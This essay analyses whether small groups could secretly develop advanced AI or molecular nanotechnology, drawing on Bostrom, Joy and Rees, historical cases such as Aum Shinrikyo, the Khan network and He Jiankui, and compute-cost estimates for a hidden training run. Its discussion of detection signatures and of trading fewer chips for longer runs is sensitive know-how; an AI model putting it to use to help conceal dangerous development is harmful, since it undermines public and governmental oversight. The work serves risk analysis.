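# Secret development of advanced AI or nanotechnology by small groups, and whether it could stay secret

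## What is secret development, and why is it feared?

Secret development is work on a technology that the developers conceal from people who might stop it. States have long run secret weapons programmes, and other states are used to looking for them. A small group with no government behind it might also be able to develop advanced artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology, and finish before any government knew.

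In a covert project, people develop a technology while hiding the project's existence, location or true capability from the authorities. Outsiders may know that work is going on but not where, or they may know the address and the staff but underestimate what the staff have built. In 1954 the world knew that the United States was building hydrogen bombs, but the Castle Bravo test was meant to be a secret experiment with a new lithium-based design. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15. Fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and the secret test became an international incident. Such fallout is a signature, an observable trace of a project. Other signatures include power use, heat, purchases and missing specialists.

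A project can also be secret from some people but not others. A company may hide its work from rivals while telling its regulator everything. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, kept its purpose from the public while Soviet spies reported on it from inside.

The difficulty of keeping development secret depends on who is doing it. A private group has no police to protect its secret, usually has no business reason for buying large amounts of specialised equipment, and has to hide from the state where it operates. Insiders at a company start from a much better position because they already have the computers, staff and electricity contract, all lawful and in plain view. They need to conceal only what the equipment is doing and how capable the result has become. A state programme can classify documents, close off land and jail people who talk,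 and it hides mainly from other states. Much of what is known about detection comes from state programmes. A small group could be either easier or harder to detect, since it lacks a state's means of concealment but gives foreign intelligence services less to see and less reason to look.

### Basic terms

A modern AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and the program that uses them. Training adjusts the parameters by passing huge amounts of data through the model and correcting its errors. Running the model means using the finished parameters to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes an enormous amount of computation. Running one copy takes far less, though running thousands of copies can still take a lot.

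Compute is the computing power that goes into training or running AI systems. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. For hardware the usual yardstick is the H100-equivalent, an amount of compute equal to that of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022. An H100 can manage at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number formats common in training, and a real run might get 40% of that. The two measures fit together simply:

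time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second that each chip achieves)

A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take one H100 nearly 800 years, or 10,000 H100s about a month. In theory, a group could therefore use fewer chips and run them for longer. Fewer chips are easier to hide, but the group would have to keep the secret for longer.

Anyone can download and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A group that starts from such a model skips most of the training, and with it most of the work that outsiders could notice. But the authorities can also download and study the original model.

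Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way of making products with machines that place molecules in chosen positions. The engineer Eric Drexler popularized the idea in the 1980s. No one has built a general-purpose machine of this kind, so no one knows exactly what building one would require. That makes a secret project harder to assess than one in AI.

### The fear of small groups

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, stated the fear early and forcefully in *Why the future doesn't need us*, a 2000 essay in Wired magazine. He argued that nuclear weapons had required closely guarded information and raw materials that were effectively unavailable, and that chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to be large. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (in which Joy included intelligent machines) would need neither large facilities nor rare materials.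 "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote. He thought the danger was greater because the products might copy themselves, so that one small release could grow without further effort, and because companies were developing the technologies for profit, whereas government laboratories had developed the earlier weapons.

Joy's sentence is about using a technology, but a secret project has to develop it first, and a technology that is cheap to use can still be very expensive to create. His forecasts also give some reason for caution. He thought the breakthrough to molecular "assemblers" was quite likely within twenty years, and that period ended in 2020 without it. Physicists had earlier persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work at all, but he changed his mind after hearing in 1999 that molecular electronics had become practical. A circuit with single-molecule components is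 far from a machine that builds things, so I would not put much weight on his inference.

On AI, Joy expected computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 to be available in quantity by 2030. He was right to take computing power seriously, but he did not foresee that the most capable systems would come from large data centres full of specialised chips with a very concentrated supply chain. That is close to the opposite of a technology that needs no large facilities.

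John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid raised a related objection in a chapter of *The Invisible Future* that replied to Joy. They criticized tunnel vision in predictions about technology and urged society to look at the material environments on which any self-replicating technology would depend. Their objection moves the argument from knowledge to materials, where evidence is easier to find, but it doesn't refute Joy, since some environments supply everything a replicator needs.

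Martin Rees, a British cosmologist, was more concerned with the people. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, published in America as *Our Final Hour*, he put the odds of civilisation surviving the century at no better than even. The South China Morning Post's *Scientists* quotes a passage in which he says the danger could come from malice or misadventure. Rees had also bet $1,000, hoping to lose, that an accidental or deliberate release of engineered pathogens would kill a million people by 2020, according to The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*. In arguing for the bet, he compared the regulation of dangerous biology to drug laws, which no state fully enforces though every state has them.

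Rees raised this concern again in his foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He wrote that misusing synthetic biology might not even require an organised network, "just a fanatic or a weirdo" with the outlook of someone who writes computer viruses, and that millions of people would have access to the relevant expertise.

The drug comparison fits biology well, because a small laboratory can do a lot with ordinary supplies, but it fits less well for any technology that depends on a scarce product from a few factories.

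Steven Pinker, the psychologist who took the other side of Rees's bet, replied that very few people want senseless destruction, since otherwise every city would see bombings and sabotage daily. This is a strong argument against Rees's fear of a lone fanatic, but a weaker one against the fear of covert development in general. People might build advanced AI in secret because they want money, distrust their government, or believe they will handle the technology better than anyone else. They could still cause a catastrophe by accident, which was the other half of Rees's worry.

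In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky summed up the fear in his "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which holds that every eighteen months "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point." *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* treats the line as a tongue-in-cheek nod to Gordon Moore, who predicted the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Nobody has measured either figure. The serious claim is that the skill and resources needed to cause a catastrophe keep falling, so a project beyond any small group today may be within reach of one later.

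### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most careful version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

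Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret further. Even if he won over President Roosevelt and the government banned nuclear physics, dismissed physicists would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. Employees would let details slip, and scientists abroad would make the discovery themselves. Once the knowledge had spread, the government could only try to control the materials, which would mean confiscating glass, metal and batteries from an entire civilisation. In the real world, nine states have nuclear weapons and no private group is believed ever to have had one. Bostrom attributes this to luck, because building the weapons happens to require something scarce.

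He generalises the story into a hypothesis that, at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He calls it a "Type-1" vulnerability when destruction becomes too easy for small groups.

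Under this definition, the harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to count. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and Bostrom doubts this would quite count. If the same five people could in a year make a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

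Even a very unlikely act becomes likely if enough people are able to carry it out. If *n* people have the means and each has an independent chance *p* of acting, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a million, that chance is about 63% for a million people and about 0.01% for a hundred. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people have the means, and a scarce ingredient keeps that number down.

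Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false, and he considers what degree of surveillance a vulnerable world would need. The economist Robin Hanson, replying in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted warnings that small groups could do ever more damage with guns, poison, germs, hacking and other means, and said he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of them. This seems to me a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's law, which asserts a trend. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only one bad discovery and no gradual trend before it.

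Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, asked when the scenario would apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities. She was concerned that very many people might be able to build an unsafe AGI before anyone could build a safe one. She thought this most likely if making AGI safe were much harder than building it, if progress depended more on software than on compute, if the compute available to individuals grew quickly, and if organisations could not keep their software secret for long. She observed that smaller teams were already close behind the large organisations and were reproducing impressive results with far fewer resources.

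Poor security makes a covert project hard to keep secret, and the resulting leaks also give later covert projects methods to copy. A group that repeats known work needs less talent and time than one that goes first, and much of the fear is about these later groups.

### Inputs, signatures and time

Whether a covert project could succeed depends first on what it needs. Every project needs knowledge, but knowledge is easy to copy and hard to detect. Equipment, materials, electricity, skilled people and money are more useful signs for anyone trying to find the project, provided it can't use substitutes. The glass and batteries in Bostrom's story were essential, but having them didn't reveal a project because everyone had them. Fissile material is essential for nuclear weapons and also rare, and the work of making it is easy to notice.

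An input that a secret project can't do without helps a searcher only if its use leaves a trace that stands out from ordinary activity. Every building uses electricity, for example, so the amount and pattern of use have to be unusual for the place. Someone with the power to act must also notice the trace and understand what it means, so a purchase record in a file that no one reads doesn't expose the project.

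Discovery also has to come in time, because a project only needs to stay secret until it succeeds. This matters especially when the result is easy to copy. A trained AI model is a set of files, and if copies already exist elsewhere, raiding the project's building may achieve little.

If the chance of discovery is the same each year, *h*, the chance of staying hidden for *T* years is (1 − *h*)ᵀ. At 20% a year, a one-year project has an 80% chance of finishing undiscovered, a five-year project 33% and a ten-year project 11%. The real risk varies, rising when a group buys equipment or falls out with a member, but the formula shows the drawback of using fewer chips for longer. A group that halves its chips roughly doubles the length of its training run, so it is more likely to stay hidden throughout the run only if the smaller installation cuts the yearly risk of discovery by more than about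 half.

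## What happened when small groups pursued dangerous technology in secret?

In March 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The cult had been working on biological and chemical weapons, with interruptions, for about five years. This is the best-documented private project of its kind. This section also covers four other cases: an American exercise in which young physicists designed an atomic bomb from published literature, the nuclear smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the birth of gene-edited babies in China, and an unlicensed laboratory in a Californian warehouse. None of these people worked on AI or molecular manufacturing, so the cases provide evidence about secrecy, skill and the attention of the authorities, but only indirect evidence about those two technologies.

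### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, some two dozen properties there and offices in three other countries, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations put its assets at $1 billion in *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995). Few private groups have that much money. Far fewer people knew the secret, since roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks themselves. Ordinary followers staffed the production buildings, probably often without knowing what they were making.

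The fullest inside account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012; first published 2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed key members of the group, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had shown little interest in its biological programme because it had hurt nobody.

Shoko Asahara, the cult's leader, ordered the biological work after the cult had spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary election and won almost no votes. That year members drove trucks around two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building and the Imperial Palace, spraying a liquid they believed contained a deadly toxin. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. Danzig's team estimated from the members' own figures that the cult produced about 450 tonnes of the liquid. In 1993 the cult sprayed anthrax from the roof of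 its building in a residential part of Tokyo. Some birds and pets may have died, but no people did.

Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous organism. Its members had avoided the legitimate collections that supply laboratories, presumably because investigators might have traced a purchase back to them. The need for secrecy had therefore damaged the project before production began. The head of the biological programme had trained as a virologist and knew little about handling bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the study's launch, as reported in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) from the Center for a New American Security, the Washington think tank that published the study. Senior members also exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please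 Asahara. The cult sprayed the liquid even though mice had shown no ill effects from it. An outside expert could have told them it was harmless, but they couldn't easily consult one while keeping the project secret.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the failure of such a rich and motivated group as a sign that mass-casualty bioterrorism is considerably harder than people had thought. Bleek agrees that it is harder than popular accounts suggest, but he blames much of the failure on the cult's incompetence and warns that later groups may be more capable. With only one case of this size, it is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to the difficulty of the task rather than the cult's mistakes.

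The chemical programme got much further. In June 1994, members released sarin, a nerve agent, in Matsumoto outside the lodgings of three judges who were about to rule on a land case against the cult. The attack killed seven people and injured more than 500. The subway attack killed 12 and injured about 5,500 by the Senate staff's count. Chemical weapons experts told the staff that tens of thousands could easily have died if the cult had not made mistakes in preparing and releasing the gas. Even so, Danzig and colleagues found that the cult's successes came at laboratory scale and that its factory never went into production.

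The police had plenty of warning. Most of the following comes from Bleek and the Senate staff:

- In 1989 families told police that the cult was kidnapping and beating recruits. That November a lawyer acting against the cult vanished with his wife and baby son. Cult members had murdered all three.
- In autumn 1990 police arrested three leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The cult was building chemical weapons facilities on that same land, which the police did not know.
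- In June 1993 about 100 residents complained of fumes from the cult's Tokyo building. Police collected samples, and nobody tested them until after the subway attack.
- In July 1994, two weeks after Matsumoto, a strong smell spread from the cult's rural compound. Members refused to let the police in, and the police took the matter no further.
- Late in 1994 members broke into an electronics company and a Mitsubishi factory to steal technical information.
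- In January 1995 Kyle Olson, an analyst outside government, described Matsumoto as a terrorist rehearsal and predicted a sarin attack on the Tokyo subway.

The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records that Japanese newspapers had also reported sarin at or near the compound and linked the cult to Matsumoto. The local police, meanwhile, had focused on a resident who kept chemicals at home. The Los Angeles Times (2001) wrote of the authorities, "Most of the clues were right in front of them." The usual explanations are that police were wary of a legally registered religion and that separate forces each held part of the evidence.

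An ordinary crime finally led the police to act. In February 1995 members abducted a man whose sister belonged to the cult, and he died while they held him. Police planned to search the cult's premises as early as 22 March, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025). Asahara learned of the plan, and the cult attacked the subway on 20 March, apparently to disrupt the investigation. Takashi Kakimi, who ran the National Police Agency's criminal bureau at the time, has since blamed "indecision" for the delay. In *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, an article about Kakimi's book, another officer argues that nobody could have foreseen the attack. That is hard to reconcile with Olson's prediction, though an outsider's prediction is not evidence for a warrant. The timing also suggests that a group has a reason to use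 whatever it has once it knows it is about to lose its secret.

Police attention still disrupted the cult's weapons work, often by accident. After the 1990 arrests the cult expected a raid, so it dismantled its weapons facilities and did not resume biological work until 1992. After the police visit of July 1994 it destroyed the equipment it had used to release gas in Matsumoto, which left it with no tested means of release for the subway attack. CNAS describes the police pursuit as "remarkably lax" but says the occasional interventions made the cult shelve its programmes several times. "Paranoia is an important disruptive factor," Danzig said. Each interruption also meant the cult had to stay hidden for longer.

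Asahara's followers kept going despite all this. According to the Danzig study, quoted by Fox News, terrorists "need time" and will use it for trial and error, which carries its own risks. Aum's errors delayed it by years but did not expose it, because the people who could have interpreted them were not looking. Bleek concludes that a failed attack may be an early warning of a more effective one.

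### The Nth Country Experiment

Aum's biological team had money and buildings but not the knowledge it needed. The Nth Country Experiment at Livermore, one of the two American nuclear weapons laboratories, tested the opposite case. From 1964 to 1967, the laboratory had a few young physicists design a nuclear weapon using only public information. The experiment was named after the "Nth country problem", the question of which country would be next to get the bomb.

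Livermore started with two recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. None of the three had experience with nuclear weapons, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) says they had little or none with nuclear physics. The laboratory expected them to need a year. Working part-time, they took nearly three years and put in about three person-years, according to documents the National Security Archive (2025) published.

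The managers took great care not to help the physicists. The physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have revealed that they were on the right track. They also had to avoid classified papers, but they still needed security clearances because American law treats any nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

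They could have finished much sooner with a simpler type of weapon, but they chose a harder one, partly because it had more potential and partly because they found the problem more appealing. Two reviewers pointed out that a government in a hurry might have preferred quick results. By December 1966 the designers had a design for a bomb that would fit in an aeroplane or a truck, detailed enough for a machine shop to build from. They learned only after their final briefing at Livermore that the bomb would have worked, with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

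The three students who designed an atomic bomb had a good deal of help besides the library that the usual summary mentions. They could use Livermore's computers for their calculations. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, James Frank, the veteran weapon designer who edited the report, suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of published research. The students saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test explosion, which is very hard to hide.

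The biggest omission was the plutonium, which the physicists assumed their imaginary country would somehow get. An appendix to the report estimates that producing it would require a large reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, then about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. In today's money the plant alone would cost nearly $600 million. Although three people reading journals would be almost impossible to notice, the reactor and its workforce would be easier to detect.

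Nobody was trying to catch Dobson and Selden, so their experiment can't show how well a design team could hide. Their design took about three person-years of work, while producing the material takes several hundred people working full time.

### The Khan network

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. At the end of 1975 he took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, where he went on to run the country's enrichment laboratory. From about 1987 until 2003 he and a circle of engineers and dealers sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

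The core group was probably a few dozen people, with suppliers and workshops in many countries. Some suppliers later said they had not known what the parts were for. Most estimates of Libya's spending are about $100 million.

Western intelligence services had watched Khan since the 1970s. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan so that the agency could follow his activities. The services took much longer to learn who his foreign customers were and how much he was selling them. American and British agencies eventually recruited informants inside the network. In October 2003 they had a ship diverted to Italy, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

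The network therefore lasted about 16 years as an exporter, but for some of that time it stayed secret because the intelligence services watching it chose to wait. Waiting lets a service learn more about the rest of a network than an immediate raid would, but more equipment may get through in the meantime. Waiting is much riskier with a technology that could cause harm as soon as it works than it was with centrifuges.

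The customers got modest results for their money. Libya bought bomb design documents, centrifuges and parts, but inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing, and the country never had a working enrichment plant. Iran made its first purchases in 1987 and did not announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006, though political decisions and international pressure explain some of that delay.

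Khan is also an awkward example of a small private group, because he ran a government laboratory and sold to governments. Historians still disagree about how much Pakistan's leaders knew or approved. Without a government sponsor, a group would have had neither the technology to sell nor protection while selling it.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

Unlike the others, He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, finished his project before any authority intervened. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later.

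Investigators in Guangdong province concluded that the project began in June 2016. They found that He had raised the money himself, put together a private team and used a forged ethics approval to recruit eight couples, one of whom withdrew. It has never been entirely clear how much the work cost. He was on unpaid leave from his university in Shenzhen for much of 2018, and the university said it had known nothing about the project.

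He Jiankui had told several scientists outside his team, in the United States, about his plans, and at least one, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, knew of a pregnancy months before the announcement. Some of them urged him to stop, but none went public. Respectable colleagues who know about a secret project evidently may not expose it, particularly if each of them thinks that reporting it is somebody else's job.

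The secret ended because He Jiankui wanted credit for the work. He listed it in a public register of clinical trials in early November, and the journalist Antonio Regalado found the entry and published the story in *MIT Technology Review* on 25 November. He Jiankui had videos ready and released them at once. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan and convicted two colleagues.

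He Jiankui had not edited the girls' genes precisely as he intended, and outside scientists doubted that the changes would protect them. The quality was poor, but he faced no production barrier like those that stopped Aum or Libya. The editing method was public, the reagents were cheap, and fertility clinics already had the equipment and staff for the rest. Because all of this was in ordinary medical use, an inspector would have had almost nothing to notice. His wish for recognition is a weak safeguard, because someone working for profit or power would have had no reason to register the trial.

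### The Reedley laboratory

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found people working in an unlicensed laboratory. When officials searched the building in 2023, they found freezers, chemicals, nearly 1,000 laboratory mice and thousands of containers, some labeled with the names of dangerous pathogens.

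The company behind it made and sold Covid-19 and pregnancy tests. It had worked in the area for years, previously in nearby Fresno, but had been in this building only for months. A US House committee traced more than $1 million in payments from Chinese banks to the company. Federal prosecutors charged Jia Bei Zhu, who ran the company, with selling misbranded tests and lying to officials, and later with fraud. Nobody has produced public evidence that he was developing a weapon.

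Probably no one will ever know exactly what was in the building. Federal health officials relied largely on the labels and did not test the samples, and local authorities later destroyed the material. The House committee criticised the federal officials for not testing it. American law had no general licensing system for private laboratories that took no federal money, so no agency was responsible for knowing that this one existed, and local officials had to work out what they had found.

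At the end of January 2026, police and the FBI searched a house in Las Vegas that they linked to Zhu and found refrigerators and vials of unidentified liquid. Zhu had been in custody since October 2023. If the link is correct, the original investigators missed a second site.

The Reedley case is weak evidence about dangerous projects, since it may not have been one, but it is somewhat better evidence about detection. Its operators seem to have made little effort to disguise it, and a plumbing irregularity led to their discovery.

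### Knowing a design and being able to produce it

Frank, who edited the Livermore report, recalled a common belief after the Second World War that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper. He said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people would find it much harder to pass on understanding. Sociologists use the term tacit knowledge for skill and judgement that cannot be written down, which people acquire by practice and by working alongside others who already have them.

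The cases support him, though unevenly. Dobson and Selden had no weapons experience but produced a good bomb design, so design was less of a barrier than many officials had hoped. In nearly all the other cases, production was the larger obstacle. Libya had drawings and machinery but could not turn them into a plant. Aum produced hundreds of tonnes of liquid but lacked the skill to make what it intended or to recognise that it had failed. Only He Jiankui went quickly from a published method to a result, because hospitals and suppliers had already solved the production problem for legitimate purposes.

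The gap between designing a dangerous technology and producing it is therefore wide when production needs scarce materials or unusual equipment, and it narrows as the equipment and skills become routine in industry. Secrecy widens the gap again, because people working in secret cannot openly hire specialists, consult colleagues or have their results checked.

AI only partly fits the distinction. Training a frontier model is production, but a thief who copies the finished files gets a working product, which was not possible with a reactor. A covert group working on molecular manufacturing would be in a worse position than Dobson and Selden, who knew that others had already built what they were trying to design.

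### Projects that nobody found

These cases are a biased sample because they include only projects that became known. If the authorities and the press find a fraction *q* of covert projects, they miss an average of (1 − *q*)/*q* projects for each one they find. Excluding the Livermore exercise leaves four cases, which would imply about one missed project if *q* were 80% and about 36 if it were 10%. We cannot determine from these cases alone which value of *q* is closer to the truth.

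The authorities learned what the Aum cult had been spraying in 1990 and 1993 only after the arrests that followed the subway attack. If Asahara had lost interest in weapons in 1993, the most extensive private biological weapons programme yet discovered might be missing from the record. Even state programmes have left gaps of this kind. The scale of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, became known only when defectors revealed it.

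The known cases may not be representative. Groups that fail and disband are hard to find, so small groups may do even worse than these cases suggest. Careful groups are also hard to find, so the known ones may be unusually clumsy. Using a weapon tends to expose its makers, so it is unlikely that many private groups have secretly caused mass casualties. That reasoning doesn't apply to a group that builds something valuable and keeps it for private use.

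| Case | People and money | Duration | What stayed hidden | What failed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | About a dozen leaders in a cult of 10,000; $1 billion in assets | 1990–95, with breaks | The weapons work, despite many complaints | Biological production; the chemical factory | A kidnapping inquiry, then the subway attack |
| Nth Country Experiment | Three physicists; about three person-years | 1964–67 | Nothing from the government, which ran it | Nothing in the design; they made no material | Not a covert project |
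| Khan network | Probably a few dozen people; about $100 million from Libya | About 1987–2003 | The customers and the scale of sales | Libya's enrichment plant | Informants and a diverted ship |
| He Jiankui | A small private team; total cost unclear | 2016–18 | The embryo editing and the pregnancies | Precision of the edits | A public trial entry and his own videos |
| Reedley | A small company; over $1 million from Chinese banks | Months in Reedley, years in the area | The laboratory's existence | No weapons aim known | A garden hose |

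## How much computing power would a small group need to build advanced AI?

A covert AI project would need a lot of computing power, and how much depends on its aim. Repeating what the leading companies did two or three years ago takes far less than matching them today. A group that wanted to overtake them would need either comparable computing power or a much better method.

### What the largest training runs use

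The largest training run with a public estimate took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps a large database of AI models. That run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* gives 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3, 3.8 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 3 × 10²⁵ for Grok-2. The Grok-2 figure is fairly precise because xAI and Musk disclosed a good deal about the chips and the training time. The GPT-4o figure is much rougher, and Epoch AI estimates only that GPT-4.1 took more than 10²⁵.

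There is no public estimate of the training compute for the leading closed models of 2026, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued after Grok 4, the largest runs of late 2026 would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That estimate may be too high, since Epoch's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* observes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

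A decade ago, the most expensive training run cost under a million dollars. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart of Epoch's estimates, puts the figure now at hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Companies spend far more than that in total. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, though much of that presumably pays for serving customers.

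### A thousand chips for ninety days

Suppose a group has 1,000 H100s and gets 40% of their peak speed out of them for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds:

1,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is close to the training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

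The money is within reach of many private groups. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP to dollars like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 1,000 chips would run for a total of 2.16 million chip-hours. At Denain and Wu's assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that would cost between $3.2 million and $6.5 million, which Aum Shinrikyo could have afforded many times over.

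But 40% would be a good result for beginners. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for the main stage of training at two Chinese companies, and much less for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model improves by trial and error. At 15% to 35%, the group would get between 1.2 × 10²⁴ and 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Even at 40%, Grok 4's training run was about 160 times larger. To match it in 90 days, the group would need roughly 160,000 chips, which would cost $500 million to $1 billion to rent. With its 1,000 chips, it would need 40 years. At a 20% yearly risk of discovery, the chance of staying hidden that long is about one in 7,500.

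Such a run wouldn't be sensible anyway. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* puts the economic limit at about nine months, beyond which a developer generally does better to wait and start later with better chips and methods. Nine months on 1,000 H100s yields about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

### How soon could better methods close the gap?

The group could also wait, because better software and training data keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, a 160-fold gap closes in ln 160 ÷ ln *r* years. Published estimates of *r* vary widely.

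In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that efficiency had improved by a factor of 2.83 a year, or 22,000 over the whole period. This rate is often quoted as about three times a year, at which the gap would close in about 4.6 years.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, question what that rate measures. They removed modern components from a small model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Most components reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. The big gains came from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The other was a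 better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their reference size for 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The two changes accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain was perhaps 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over a decade. People working with one or two chips have therefore gained much less from better methods than the headline rate implies. The objection applies less to a group with 1,000 H100s, whose 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is well above the reference size.

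The extrapolation is long, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, which Epoch AI thinks may be the main source of progress. If so, a small group benefits only from data that others publish or that it can generate itself, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is more sceptical still. He thinks changes to the learning algorithm, apart from the Transformer, have improved efficiency about tenfold since 2018, or some 30% a year, and that better data has added an amount he can't quantify. He also disputes a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. He suspects this figure double-counts some hardware improvements as software improvements.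 Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, notes that he has no experience of training language models.

Six times a year is a middling estimate of software progress, and would close the gap in 2.8 years. Epoch AI's review of the literature found estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year and concluded that "several times" was reasonably well supported. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend, so researchers fit trends to a handful of models. One such fit gave 30,000 times a year. Parker Whitfill, an economist, has argued that a common statistical method could also mislead, because it treats all laboratories as having equally good software at any one time. The review's best guess is ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between two and 50. Across that range, the gap would close in 1.3 to 7.3 years.

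The fastest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns about the dangers of superintelligent AI. It covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of performance on a combined benchmark, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them. The median of these lines gave a rate of 16 times a year, and a subjectively weighted average gave 60. At those rates, the gap would close in 1.8 or 1.2 years.

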